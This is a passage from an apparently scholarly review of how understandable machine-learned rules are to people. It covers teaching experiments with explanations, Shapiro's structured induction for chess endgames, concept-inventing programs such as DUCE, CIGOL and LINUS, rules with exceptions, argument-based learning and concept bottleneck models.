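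A learning program produced rules for positions that the first player can win in one, two or three moves. The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, for example, a player makes a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can then block only one pair.

Participants first chose moves in 15 test positions, five for each length of win. They then practised on nine positions and learned after each choice which move was right. The explanation group also saw text and pictures based on the program's rules. Finally, everyone chose moves in 15 rotated or reflected versions of the first set. The researchers analysed the 58 of 90 online participants whose first scores were close to average, with 29 in each group.

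| Positions won in | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| One move | No clear difference |
| Two moves | Better than the control group (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Worse after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Testing three kinds of position gives three chances of a false positive. A simple correction is to divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by three, and only the harmful effect is significant at the resulting threshold of about 0.017. There was also a trial with 13 students, but the control group in its main analysis had only two people, which is too few to support a conclusion.

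Ai and colleagues explain the results by a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first is on how many possible rules a learner has to consider. In their model, each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32, so a two-clause rule is one of 1,024 possibilities and a four-clause rule is one of about a million. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion. The second limit is on the effort of using the rule, which they measure by counting the symbols a program handles as it runs. They expect a rule to help only if using it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because a player can just look for the winning move.

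The explanation fits all three results, but the researchers derived one of its limits from the same experiment. They inferred from participants' written answers that the online group could manage about two clauses and the students about four. Positions won in three moves also require the most thinking ahead, so the harm might come from the difficulty of the task rather than the length of the rule. A researcher could separate these two causes by teaching a long and a short rule for the same positions.

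The written answers also show that participants could choose a good move without being able to explain why it was good. The researchers asked participants to describe the strategy behind some of their moves, favouring moves that had been wrong or slow. Students in the explanation group gave 19 answers about positions won in three moves. None met the standard for a good description, yet 74% of the moves were right. An examiner would therefore have needed both the moves and the explanations to judge what these students could do and what they could explain.

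### The order and length of explanations

The order in which people learn tasks can also affect how well they understand a rule. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people without a programming background to sort objects by weight on a balance using merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones. Participants who first learned the simpler task of merging two sorted lists sorted better than those who learned the two tasks in the opposite order. Some participants rediscovered the strategy of dividing the problem into parts, and those who also saw explanations of the learned rules adapted their methods and performed better. Comprehensibility therefore depends partly on what readers already know, and people who can't understand a rule in isolation may understand it after learning simpler material first.

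People wrote the explanation templates in these experiments, which takes expert effort for every new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether language models could do this work instead. The task was to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test is the one that splits the possible faults most evenly, and finding it takes the same calculation that ID3 uses to choose an attribute. With six possible faults, a test that splits them three and three gains 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single fault from the other five gains only 0.65 bits.

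A program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules. Two language models described the rules in plain English, and a third turned the descriptions into an explanation. Three models then judged the explanations. Two of them had also written explanations, so they were partly judging their own work. The judges rated these explanations above the handmade templates from the earlier game and sorting experiments. The researchers checked the highest-rated explanations themselves and rejected some that contained serious errors, such as ignoring the structure of the circuit.

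The analysis covered 144 people recruited online. Forty learned from practice with feedback alone, 62 also received the explanations from the language models, and 42 received short explanations by an expert. Each person then chose the first test to make in each of 15 problems: five about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy could be used to solve all of them. A choice scored 1 if it gained as much information as possible and 0 if it gained none.

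The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The explanations may still have had a small effect, which a trial with groups of this size can miss. But the judging models' high ratings had suggested that the explanations would be good for teaching, and the trial found no sign that they were.

Among the 56 people who had done well on the first problem, the expert's short explanations led to better results on circuits than practice alone (p = 0.046) or the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). The researchers suggest that the longer explanations took more effort than the task was worth. The result fits the idea of a cognitive window, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a subgroup chosen by performance on a single problem, so it needs a new trial. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may write better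 explanations, but another model's approval would not be enough to show that they do.

### Testing the 177-node tree

The same methods could replace Michie's anecdote with a measurement. Club players would be better participants than chess masters, who already classify nearly all such positions correctly. All the players could study the same classified positions. A random third would study nothing else, another third would also study the tree but give it back before the test, and the rest would study the tree and keep it during the test. Half of the new positions in the test should be lost, so that nobody can score well by always giving the more common answer.

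If only the players who kept the tree did well, the tree would be possible to follow but too large to remember. If those players also did badly, the researcher could give some players the correct attribute values for each position. An improvement would show that players had trouble recognising the attributes on the board, not following the branches. The researcher could also ask players who classified positions correctly to explain a few of their answers, since a good score would not show that they knew why the tree worked.

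## Restructuring the problem with an expert: structured induction

A developer can make a learned classifier easier to read by inducing several small trees, each with a purpose that people recognise, instead of one large tree. Shapiro and Tim Niblett, a colleague at Edinburgh, developed this idea into a method called structured induction. They adapted it from structured programming, in which programmers divide a large task into procedures that they can write and check separately. In structured induction, people divide the task, but a machine induces the rule for each part from examples.

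### From one problem to several small ones

The expert first names the properties of a case that matter most to the decision. A programmer then helps the expert decide which of these to write directly as attributes. Any property that is too complicated becomes a subproblem, which the expert splits in the same way. They continue until the programmer can write every remaining property as a short piece of code.

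They then build the trees from the bottom up. The programmer writes the attributes for one of the lowest subproblems, the expert or a database supplies classified examples, and ID3 induces a tree. Once the expert approves this tree, it becomes an attribute of the problem one level up. The higher tree tests it by name, so people can work on the higher level without thinking about how the lower tree reaches its answer.

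Experts find it hard to supply a complete training set in advance, so Shapiro wrote an interactive version of ID3. The expert looks at the current tree and tries to think of a case it will get wrong. If the new example contradicts the tree, the program adds it to the training set and can induce a new tree. If the tree is right but the combination of attribute values is new, the program stores the example and checks it against later trees. It also reports any clash with an earlier example so the expert and the programmer can look for the cause.

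For the harder of his two endgames, Shapiro also limited each tree to seven attributes and the code for each attribute to one screen. He applied the first limit strictly and treated the second as a guideline. When the code for one attribute grew to 55 lines, he turned that attribute into a subproblem with five attributes of its own. This increased the code to 61 lines, but no single attribute took more than 21.

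A special programming tool helped keep attributes short by treating the board as a grid of 64 yes-or-no values. For example, to find out whether the black king can capture a pawn, the program marks the squares next to each king, removes the white king's squares from the black king's, and checks whether the pawn is on one of the remaining squares.

### Whether the pawn can run

The first experiment was on king and pawn against king, with Black to move. Niblett acted as the expert, and a database supplied the classes. One of the five subproblems was whether the pawn can run, meaning it can promote safely without any move by the white king. The pawn can run in 36,958 of the 83,622 legal positions. A simple search would go 9 ply deep and might examine up to 30,000 positions, but the induced tree needs at most eight tests.

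In the table below, *p* is the number of moves the pawn needs to promote. The black king's distance from the promotion square, *k*, is the length of the shortest route that avoids every square the white king attacks.

| Test, in order | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does a special pattern at the edge of the board force the black king to retreat? | Can run | Next test |
| Can the black king get in front of the pawn? | Cannot run | Next test |
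| Is the white king in front of the pawn? | Cannot run | Next test |
| Can the black king capture the pawn at once? | Cannot run | Next test |
| Is Black in stalemate, or would advancing the pawn cause stalemate? | Cannot run | Next test |
| Is *k* less than *p* + 2? | Next test | Can run |
| Is *k* less than *p* + 1? | Cannot run | Next test |
| Does the white king keep the black king away from the promotion square? | Can run | Cannot run |

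The last three tests describe a race in which Black moves first. If *k* is at most *p*, the black king arrives before the pawn promotes. If *k* is at least *p* + 2, it arrives too late even to capture the new queen. If *k* is *p* + 1, the black king can capture the queen unless the white king prevents it.

The table corrects the wording of the two distance tests. According to Shapiro, the first test checks whether the pawn's distance is greater than the king's distance plus two, and the second checks whether it is greater than the king's distance plus one. With this wording, a "yes" to the first would guarantee a "yes" to the second, and no position could reach the last test. The tree makes sense if we add the two and the one to the pawn's distance instead. The computer's answers were correct throughout, so this is another case of misleading labels, this time in a tree designed for people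 to read.

Each test in this tree either gives the answer or leads to the next test, so people can read the tree as a list of questions. Shapiro called such trees linear. All the trees in the first experiment were linear, and he suggested that this form might match the expert's own view of the problem.

### The results for king and pawn against king

The other four subproblems covered pawns at the side of the board, pawns on the seventh rank, pawns on the fifth or sixth, and positions in which the white king can reach a commanding square ahead of a pawn further back. With these trees as attributes, ID3 built a top-level tree that classifies a position as won if any of the five subproblems is true.

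This tree still needed one more attribute, because sometimes White has two plans and Black can stop either, but not both. In one such position, Black can stop the pawn from running by moving the king to g6, g7 or g8, but can stop the white king's plan only by moving to h6. Each subproblem is false on its own, yet White wins. Niblett had already shown that a similar split into subproblems was sufficient with White to move, but with Black to move the split missed this interaction.

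For comparison, Shapiro gave ID3 all the low-level attributes at once and varied its settings to produce 128 unstructured trees. These trees and the structured ones made no errors on the full database.

| Measure | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 60 | 304 |
| Nodes | 83, in six trees | 79, in one of the smallest trees |
| Time to classify a position | 19.1 ms | 23.9 ms on average (13.9 to 32.9) |
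| Computer time to induce the rules | 2.6 seconds | 140 seconds |

The structured trees were faster than the average unstructured tree but slower than the best. A developer who cared only about speed could generate many unstructured trees and keep the fastest. But a table of all the answers took only 4.5 ms per position, and even when running time was multiplied by memory use, its score was less than half that of the structured trees. Once the table existed, the trees' main advantage was that people might be able to read them.

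The work took about six man-weeks, at least half of them spent on special cases in two of the subproblems. For pawns at the side of the board, the team started with four attributes and needed ten after eight rounds of revision. A change that removed one clash often caused others.

### King and pawn against king and rook

In the second experiment, White has a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, and it is White's turn. Black has a king and rook. There are 209,718 legal positions, of which 129,825 are won for White.

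White normally wins by promoting the pawn unless Black can exploit some delay, so the team split the problem by type of delay. The white king may be in check or standing on the promotion square, or Black may threaten checkmate. Black's rook may also be able to attack the white king and the new queen together, either from one end of the line they share (a skewer) or from between them (a fork).

The finished classifier had nine trees on four levels, with 108 nodes in all. Unlike the first experiment, this one began without a database. Shapiro and two students at the University of Illinois, Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, made the first version in four man-weeks, although none of them was a strong player. The chess master Danny Kopec then supplied positions intended to break it, exposing 23 bugs over three stages that took another six man-weeks.

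| Stage | Examples supplied so far | Positions misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,918 |
| 2 | 181 | 227 |
| 3 | 261 | 69 |
| 4 | 364 | 15 |

The team did not know these error counts at the time, because a database became available only after the fourth stage. They then corrected the last 15 errors in under two hours. The team had built a classifier that was right in 99.99% of positions without a database, but they needed one to measure its accuracy and make it perfect.

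Shapiro found that 61 examples were enough to rebuild the structured trees, compared with 175 for an unstructured tree. The figure of 61 doesn't measure the expert's work, because people had supplied 364 examples, including 39 duplicates, to build the trees originally.

The 50 unstructured trees that he generated for this ending averaged 95.6 nodes, fewer than the 108 in the structured version. Their running time multiplied by memory use was also 15.5% lower on average. If the structured version is easier to read despite this, the likely reason is that each part has a name and a reader can consider it separately.

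### How much the structure contributed

Shapiro next gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the structure. The resulting 66 trees classified 72.1% of positions correctly on average. Labelling every position as won would have been right 62% of the time, so the trees had learned rather little.

Shapiro used entropy to estimate how much information was missing. Someone who knows only what share of positions are won has 0.959 bits of uncertainty about each one, and a perfect rule removes all of it. A rule that is right 72.1% of the time, whichever answer it gives, leaves −0.721 log₂ 0.721 − 0.279 log₂ 0.279 = 0.854 bits, so it removes only 0.105 bits. The 66 trees removed slightly more, 0.151 bits on average. He credited the structure with the other 0.808 bits, or 84% of the total.

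He warned that ID3 might be partly responsible for this result. With the structure, ID3 chose among a few attributes at a time. Without it, ID3 had to choose among all 36, and with only 61 examples some irrelevant attributes will seem useful by chance. A different learning program might have lost less without the structure.

The estimate also depends on which tree we use. The best of the 66 removed 0.410 bits, which would reduce the structure's share to 57%. The examples also favoured the structured version, because people had chosen them to illustrate its parts. Shapiro suggested but did not run the reverse test, trying to rebuild the structured trees from the 175 examples that had been enough for an unstructured one.

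Gaines later obtained a rather different result with Induct, a program that learns rules with exceptions. He gave it all 3,196 distinct descriptions of positions in this ending but not the experts' division of the problem. The top level of the graph it produced was very similar to one he had derived from Shapiro's structure, although the rarer exceptions differed.

The two results are compatible because structure can make up for a shortage of examples, but a program with every description may not need it. However, Induct used attributes that people had devised while dividing the problem, and Gaines recognised that these still contained the experts' knowledge. Shapiro did not know how he would have found adequate attributes without first dividing the problem. A comparison that starts with finished attributes therefore leaves out an important part of what the structure contributed.

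### A classifier that explains its answers

The explanations that helped to correct the last 15 errors came from a technique called self-commenting. Each attribute and subproblem has a question attached, and each possible result has an answer. As the classifier runs, it prints each question and answer, indented by its level in the structure, so an expert can see which attribute gave the wrong value. Shapiro reported that errors of similar subtlety had earlier taken about twenty times as long to correct.

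One of his examples has the white king on g8, the pawn on a7, the black king on c7 and the rook on d4. The printout, slightly shortened and reworded, is:

```
Is the position won for White?
    White can safely capture the rook: no
    a black piece controls the promotion square: no
    White is in stalemate: no
    Black has a delayed skewer: no
    Black can delay the promotion
        with a threat of checkmate: no
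        because the white king is on a8: no
        because the white king is in check: no
        with a double attack
            white king on an edge, but not on a8: yes
            black king in the rook's way: no
            promoted pawn attacks the black king: no
            king that controls the rook's target square: Black's
        double attack works: yes
    delay works: yes
Position won for White: no
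```

White promotes the pawn to a queen on a8, and Black's rook moves to d8, between the queen and the white king. The rook gives check and attacks the queen. If the queen takes the rook, the black king takes the queen and the game is drawn. If the white king moves away, the rook takes the queen.

The full printout contains 19 questions, and the answer to the first appears only at the end. Shapiro therefore proposed putting the decisive facts first, and Ivan Bratko suggested also leaving out tests that had not affected the result. For this position, the shortened printout would include only the four conditions for the double attack and the conclusions that follow from them. The shortened form is easier to read but less useful for finding errors, because the error may be in one of the omitted tests.

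An explanation of this kind can also give an odd reason for a correct answer. In two of the experts' examples, White was already checkmated. The classifier correctly called both positions not won, but the reason it gave for one was that the white king was on a8, and for the other that the king was in check. Shapiro had supplied an attribute for checkmate, but ID3 had left it out because other tests already covered such positions. He suggested letting experts impose rules on the induction program, for example that checkmate must appear in the tree. Checking the answers against a database would not reveal this problem, because the answers were right.

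### An expert or a database as the oracle

The two experiments also used different oracles, or sources of the correct classes. Shapiro rated how understandable the results were for each combination of method and oracle.

| Oracle | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Poor | Good |
| Expert | Not tested | Excellent |

A database gives consistent answers and can supply every case. The experts in the second experiment sometimes misclassified their own examples, which Shapiro called a major source of annoyance. Most of the misclassified examples eventually clashed with others, but he recognised that this might not happen in other fields.

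The database also had a disadvantage. It revealed every remaining failure, so the team often changed an attribute to correct a single one. The resulting attributes were cumbersome and, in Shapiro's words, "internally opaque". A tree with a simple list of tests can still be hard to follow if nobody can say exactly what the tests mean. In the second experiment, each attribute had to match the expert's description, because the expert would have to say what was wrong if the attribute failed. When an attribute became complicated, it was better to add another attribute or subproblem.

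This plausibly explains the difference between "good" and "excellent", but the ratings cannot show that the oracle caused it. The experiments used different endgames and experts, and only the second used the limit of seven attributes. To isolate the oracle's effect, a researcher would have to build two classifiers for the same endgame under the same limits, one with a database and the other with an expert.

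Outside chess, actual outcomes can sometimes serve as the oracle. Michie describes a student, Helmut Braun, who built a system to predict whether the Dow Jones share index would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next fourteen days. Braun tried training it on a professional forecaster's past predictions and, separately, on what the index had done. Michie expected training on the index's actual movements to give better predictions in general, but he did not report the accuracy of either version. Training on the forecaster's predictions captures the forecaster's mistakes as well as any skill.

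### Leaving out the exceptions

These trees are hard to read partly because they cover rare cases. Two of the eight tests for whether a pawn can run deal with the special edge pattern and with stalemate. Without them, the tree has 13 nodes instead of 17 and is still right in 99.998% of positions, with about two errors in 83,622.

Shapiro suggested that for more complex problems, a slightly inaccurate rule might be better if it stayed within Michie's human window. People could use the simple rule in nearly all cases and handle the exceptions another way, such as by looking them up in a short list.

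In the second ending, the tree for delayed skewers has 13 nodes and classifies only 101 positions. By a similar calculation from his counts, removing this tree and the test that calls it would reduce the whole structure from 108 nodes to 93 and still leave 99.95% of positions correct. Shapiro had considered placing this subproblem lower in the structure, but Kopec preferred it at the top, so the structure followed the way an expert thought about the ending, even where the theme was rare.

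The percentages give every legal position equal weight. A rule for medical diagnosis could be right in 99.95% of cases and still fail on the disease a doctor most needs to catch. Before leaving out an exception, the people responsible for a classifier need to know how often it arises and how serious an error would be. They also need a way to recognise exceptions, or they will apply the simple rule to them.

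### How good the evidence for readability is

The claim that structured induction produces understandable rules rests on the judgement of Shapiro and a few experts. Nobody measured whether other people could classify positions more accurately after studying the rules, which the later definition of comprehensibility requires them to do. Kopec and Niblett had also helped to build the classifiers, so they already knew the ideas behind them.

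The builders did learn from the work. Shapiro knew nothing about the second ending when he started, but by the later stages he felt able to discuss it with Kopec on equal terms. However, he had spent weeks devising attributes and correcting mistakes, so his progress does not show what someone would learn from reading the finished trees.

Shapiro's co-workers Gordon and Schoppers doubted the emphasis on linear trees. In a report that Shapiro included with his thesis, they wrote that they knew of "no evidence that humans cannot understand more general trees". Shapiro later concluded that people can handle linear trees of up to about seven tests, and Michie specified a programming language, CDL-1, that would accept only rules of a suitable form. But Shapiro had imposed the limit of seven before he built the second classifier, so its success doesn't show that eight tests would have been too many.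 Two of the trees in the first experiment also had more than seven.

The limit also applies to each tree, not to the whole decision. Suppose White is winning but cannot safely capture the rook. To confirm the win with the structured trees, a person has to rule out every kind of delay, which takes at least ten tests on the board. Many are quick, such as checking whether the white king is on a8, but others require thinking several moves ahead.

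Gaines found even the small trees fairly hard to understand and considered them incomprehensible when combined. He also thought the limits on attributes and code had artificially simplified some rare situations, which no longer corresponded to basic chess ideas. This too is one reader's opinion, and Gaines was proposing a different format. But it shows that the people who built the rules can approve of them while another reader finds them hard to understand.

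The English manual that Shapiro prepared from the trees provides more concrete evidence. He hoped it could be used for teaching and described it as a fairly faithful translation, but it mistranslates the rule for when Black will soon be able to attack the promotion square. In the tree, the black king must not be in the rook's way and at least one of four further conditions must hold, whereas the manual requires all four. Two of them place the black king on the a-file and on the eighth rank, so it would have to be on a8. The original subproblem is true in 27,677 positions, and the manual's version would miss nearly all of them.

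The manual also leaves out the top-level test for stalemate. These are translation errors, and the computer's trees remained correct. But a trial in which people used the manual to classify new positions would probably have exposed at least the first error. It would also have tested the most important claim, that people could use the rules.

Michie gives one piece of evidence that goes beyond expert approval, but it comes from the earlier soybean research, not from structured induction. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, improved his own rules from 83% to 93% accuracy after seeing that induced rules had reached over 99%. According to Michie, Jacobsen then adopted the induced rules as his reference material. An expert's use of rules in daily work is better evidence than a favourable comment, but Jacobsen may have chosen them for their accuracy rather than their clarity.

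### Dependence on the expert

Bloomfield, in *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction* (*Knowledge Engineering Review*), questioned whether induction had solved the problem of experts who cannot explain their methods. Experts who cannot say what their skill consists of may also be unable to choose examples that represent it fully or name all the attributes that matter. His main case was Expert-Ease, a commercial program based on ID3, but the objections also apply to structured induction, since it asks experts for examples, attributes and a way to divide the problem.

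To show how much the result depends on the attributes, Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease ten points on a graph, each labelled by whether it lay on the line Y = X. The program had X and Y as separate attributes, so it divided the graph into regions and never found the rule that the two values must be equal. Adding "X equals Y" as an attribute would have produced a tree with a single test, but whoever thought to add it would already have known the rule.

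Bloomfield also argued that a rule may seem reasonable to an expert even if it is invalid or is not the rule the expert uses. Expert approval is then a weak safeguard, because experts who take part in such projects may adopt the method's assumptions or tell the knowledge engineer what they think the engineer wants to hear.

These objections have less force in chess because, once Shapiro had a database, he could show that the rules were right whether or not masters think that way. Without such a check, an expert's approval may be the main evidence that the rules are accurate and that they are clear, and the same misunderstanding could affect both judgments. Bloomfield therefore recommended induction only where experts are confident that they can supply the important examples, attributes are clearly defined, and deeper knowledge of the subject supports the rules. He also wanted guidelines for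 unusual cases and an estimate of the consequences of wrong answers.

One expert's division of a problem can be hard to reuse, as a follow-up project showed. Robert Reinke and Daniel Fraisl, students at the University of Illinois, moved the white pawn from a7 to b7 and kept essentially the same subproblems. They built the new classifier in about two weeks. Shapiro compared it with a database and found it 94.8% correct, with nearly 11,000 errors in 206,424 positions. The first version of the original classifier had been right in 99.1% of positions. Reinke and Fraisl found that the same themes arose but with different frequencies, and they had to deal with delayed skewers in three places. They thought that starting afresh might have given a cleaner structure but would have taken much more work.

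Reinke and Fraisl also report that they could often tell what a tree should look like before they ran ID3, and that they used the program mainly to find faults in the attributes. They feared that dividing larger problems by hand might take too many hours, and suggested having a program do it as the next step.

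## Letting the machine propose the intermediate concepts

Having a program divide the problem would save experts' time, and it would matter even more in fields where no expert can divide it. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, call a field "ultra-complex" if nobody has, or could work out unaided, the concepts needed to master it. Their main candidate was the chess ending with king and queen against king and two bishops. Thompson's database had shown that the queen usually wins, contrary to the endgame books, but the longest win takes 71 moves.

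The chess scholar John Roycroft sent the moves of one such win to thirteen masters and endgame specialists and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied. One saw no special phases in the play. Another saw three phases, of 10, 33 and 28 moves, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The third placed the breaks at moves 5, 24 and 60, but wondered of such phases, "are they really there?" Roycroft had enclosed his own five-phase account of a different ending as a guide, which may have encouraged people to look for phases. Structured induction starts with an expert naming the subproblems, and these experts did not agree on any, though three replies are too few to prove that no good concepts exist.

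### Shortening rules by inventing terms

Stephen Muggleton's program DUCE looks for new concepts in a large set of specific rules, each of which may describe a single example. It has six ways of rewriting rules to make the whole set shorter. One of them finds conditions that occur together in several rules and replaces them with a new term. Michie and Hayes-Michie illustrate it with two tasks for a program that moves blocks:

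```
Before:
    task 1 if B is on A, C is on B, get B
    task 2 if B is on A, C is on B, get A

After:
    task 1 if stack, get B
    task 2 if stack, get A
    stack  if B is on A, C is on B
```

DUCE finds the repeated pair and prompts the user to name it, and the user types "stack". The new rules give the same answers as the old ones, but if every term counts as one symbol, the example grows from 8 symbols to 9. With *n* such rules, the total changes from 4*n* to 3*n* + 3, so the new term saves space only when at least four rules share the pair.

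Other rewritings are guesses. Suppose one rule classifies an animal as a fish if it is large and has gills, fins and scales, and another does so if it is small and has gills, scales and a tail. An operation called truncation replaces both with one rule that keeps only the shared conditions, gills and scales. This cuts ten symbols to three, but the new rule covers animals that neither old rule did.

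DUCE searches for the rewriting that removes the most symbols, which can favour bold guesses of this kind. A person therefore has to reject the wrong ones. When Michie's group built versions of DUCE and its successor that accepted every suggestion automatically, the programs usually adopted some incorrect rules.

In *Duce, an Oracle-Based Approach to Constructive Induction*, Muggleton (1987) used the DUCE program to restructure the rules for Shapiro's ending with the pawn on a7. Ivan Bratko, an expert on both chess and machine learning, found the new concepts meaningful. This is encouraging, but Bratko already knew Shapiro's work. Also, DUCE could only combine attributes that people had already written, so it could not invent a relation between two squares.

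### A concept built from bare squares

Muggleton's next program, CIGOL, could use variables in its rules, so a rule could refer to any file or rank instead of a particular one. *Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution* (Muggleton and Buntine, 1988) describes how CIGOL generates related sub-concepts from examples and asks a human teacher to name them.

Michie and Hayes-Michie print a session in which CIGOL learns to recognize illegal positions with king and rook against king. The user enters two illegal positions, both with the white rook on h1. The kings are diagonally adjacent in both, on c4 and d5 in one and on c5 and d6 in the other.

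1. CIGOL proposes a truncation: with the rook on h1, a position is illegal whenever the white king is on the c-file and the black king is on the d-file. The user rejects this, because the kings could be far apart.
2. CIGOL then proposes that such a position is illegal if the two kings' ranks stand in a new relation, which it labels p39. It lists the two known cases of p39, the pair 4 and 5 and the pair 5 and 6.
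3. The user names the relation "adjacent", and CIGOL adds it to its rules.

A person expects "adjacent" to hold for 5 and 4 as well as for 4 and 5, but the program's definition contains only two pairs, both in ascending order. Michie and Hayes-Michie note that someone working on another subject might have called the same relation "successor", which would exclude 5 and 4. They also argue that submitting every concept to a person ensures the finished program is correct and helps make it comprehensible. This works only if the person checks the definition rather than just recognising an idea in it.

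### Manufactured attributes

The legality problem became a standard test because the right answer is simple but hard to see in the raw data. There are 64³ = 262,144 ways to place the three pieces, and about a third are illegal. With White to move, a position is illegal if two pieces share a square, the kings are next to each other, or the black king is in check.

Each example consisted of six numbers from 1 to 8, giving the file and rank of each piece. Michie reports in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* that untrained people found no meaningful pattern after several hours. Jane Mitchell, a professional data analyst at Strathclyde University, found a complete and correct rule after two days, using whatever statistical tools she liked. Decision trees induced from 700 examples were right at most 67% of the time, the same accuracy as calling every position legal.

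Michie and Michael Bain then gave the tree program 15 more attributes, the differences between every pair of the six numbers, and the trees' accuracy on new cases rose to about 98%. A test on one coordinate cannot express "on the same file", so a tree without the differences needs a separate branch for each of the eight files. A tree with the differences only needs to check whether one of them is zero. Bloomfield's example of the line Y = X needed the same remedy, but here a program supplied the missing attribute with no advance information about which one would matter.

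The trees were still hard to understand, with 40 to 50 nodes each. Only six of the 15 differences are between two files or two ranks. The other nine are between a file and a rank and have no obvious meaning for this problem.

*Learning Nonrecursive Definitions of Relations with LINUS*, by Lavrač, Džeroski and Grobelnik, describes a program that builds attributes from relations people have chosen. LINUS applies each relation, such as "same file" or "adjacent rank", to every suitable pair of pieces and passes the results to an ordinary learning program. The paper compares LINUS with CIGOL, DUCE and FOIL. FOIL, Quinlan's program for learning logical rules, was also given relations for adjacency and order.

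| Program | Accuracy after 100 examples | Accuracy after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DUCE | 33.7% | 37.7% |
| CIGOL | 77.2% | – |
| FOIL | 90.8% | 99.7% |
| LINUS with a tree learner | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| LINUS with a rule learner | 88.4% | 99.7% |

DUCE scored about as well as a rule that calls every position illegal. CIGOL did better than always answering "legal", but it took 21.5 hours, while LINUS took about a minute on a faster computer. The programs given adjacency by people were more accurate than the one that had to invent it. The choice of learner also mattered: with only 100 examples, the two versions of LINUS differed by almost ten points.

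After post-processing, one set of rules from LINUS fit in one sentence: a position is illegal if the rook shares a file or rank with the black king, or if the kings are adjacent or on the same square. The rules correctly classified 98.5% of 5,000 new positions. A chess player can see where they fail. They don't account for the white king blocking the rook's check, or for positions that are illegal because the white king and rook share a square. The manufactured differences gave similar accuracy, but the resulting 50-node tree is harder to diagnose.

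Combining attributes to make new ones soon produces a great many. In a puzzle about classifying toy trains, Peter Turney's program started with 28 properties of a single carriage. It added 378 unordered pairs of these properties, 784 ordered pairs for one carriage in front of another, and 9 properties of the whole train, making 1,199 attributes in all. Michie thought this number small compared with the 50,000 patterns a chess master knows, but a master learns those over years of play, and a reader would meet the program's attributes all at once.

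### Rules with exceptions

Gaines kept the same attributes but changed the form of the rules, using his program Induct to learn defaults with exceptions. To classify a case, a person follows each path as long as its conditions hold and keeps the last conclusion reached on it. This format is compact when most cases have the same conclusion. In one small rook-against-knight problem, for example, the default "safe" covers 613 of 647 cases.

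For Shapiro's ending with the pawn on a7, the default is that White wins, and no exception applies in 1,616 of the 3,196 descriptions. The exceptions describe ways for Black to prevent the win. In another 53 descriptions, an exception to an exception applies, so White still wins.

One difference between Induct's rules and those Gaines based on Shapiro's structure bears on whether a program can replace the expert's division of the problem. Induct's rule for the delayed skewer added the condition that the white king must not already be in check. Gaines thought the experts had probably intended this but had not allowed for it when they chose their examples. If so, the program had found a gap in their definition.

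Induct also left out stalemate. The structured version used stalemate for 47 descriptions, but other exceptions already covered 45 of them, and another rule in Induct's version covered the other two. Induct's answers are still correct, but a stalemated player would get some other reason for the draw. Shapiro had the same problem when ID3 dropped checkmate. A learner that removes every redundant condition may remove the one a person would give as the reason.

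### Letting an expert argue with the learner

Researchers in Ljubljana dealt with this problem by letting an expert give reasons during learning. In argument-based machine learning, which Martin Možina and colleagues described in 2007, the program learns rules from classified examples, then selects one that the rules handle badly. The expert explains why this example belongs to its class, and the program must find a rule that uses the expert's reason. If the new rule also covers examples of another class, the program shows one to the expert, who refines the reason or suggests a new attribute. The expert can therefore explain one difficult case at a time instead of describing the whole subject.

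Matej Guid, Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Bratko applied the method to checkmate with bishop and knight against a lone king. White has to drive the king into a corner of the bishop's colour, which even strong players can find difficult. A database gives the best move in every position, but no plan. The researchers combined argument-based learning with a limited search, using rules to choose White's next goal and the search to find moves towards it. They turned the result into instructions for students, which three chess teachers considered suitable for teaching.

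The teachers' approval does not measure what students learn. In 2018, Muggleton and colleagues similarly objected that argument-based learning, though it produces better explanations, does not guarantee that users will understand the learned rules.

People can also rewrite the rules after a program has learned them. Michie describes a study of 55 drugs in which a logic-based learner produced 59 rules for predicting which of two drugs would be more active. Researchers used the features that appeared most often to write seven "consensus" rules. These were easier to understand and about 85% accurate, compared with about 67% for the learning programs, so editing for readability did not reduce accuracy in this case. The 85% would be somewhat too high if the researchers had seen rules learned from the test drugs when they wrote the seven.

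### Concept bottleneck models

Neural networks can be built with a similar intermediate layer. An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to a class through thousands of unnamed internal values. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020) proposed the concept bottleneck model, whose first stage estimates a score for each named concept in a list, such as "red wing" or, in an X-ray, "bone spur". The second stage predicts the class from those scores alone. In their tests on identifying birds and grading knee X-rays, the model's accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks. A user can correct a concept that the first stage got wrong and see how the final answer changes.

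A bottleneck model resembles Shapiro's structure, with its first stage in place of the lower trees. People could inspect Shapiro's lower trees, but this first stage is an opaque network, so the explanation is only as good as how well each score matches the concept it is named after.

The match can fail through concept leakage, in which a score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a model has only the concept "red wing" and must distinguish two equally common species that both have red wings. A correct yes-or-no answer would be the same for both, so the model should be right half the time. But the first stage gives a score between 0 and 1. If it gives one species about 0.90 and the other about 0.98, the second stage can separate them perfectly by testing whether the score is above 0.94.

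| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of "red wing", counting scores above 0.5 as "yes" | 100% |
| Accuracy of the species | 100% |
| Best possible accuracy from "red wing" alone | 50% |

Both accuracy figures look excellent, and the stated reason is true of every bird, but it is not the reason for the model's answer. A user can expose this by confirming that a bird of the first species has a red wing. Setting the red-wing score to 1 changes the model's correct answer to the wrong species.

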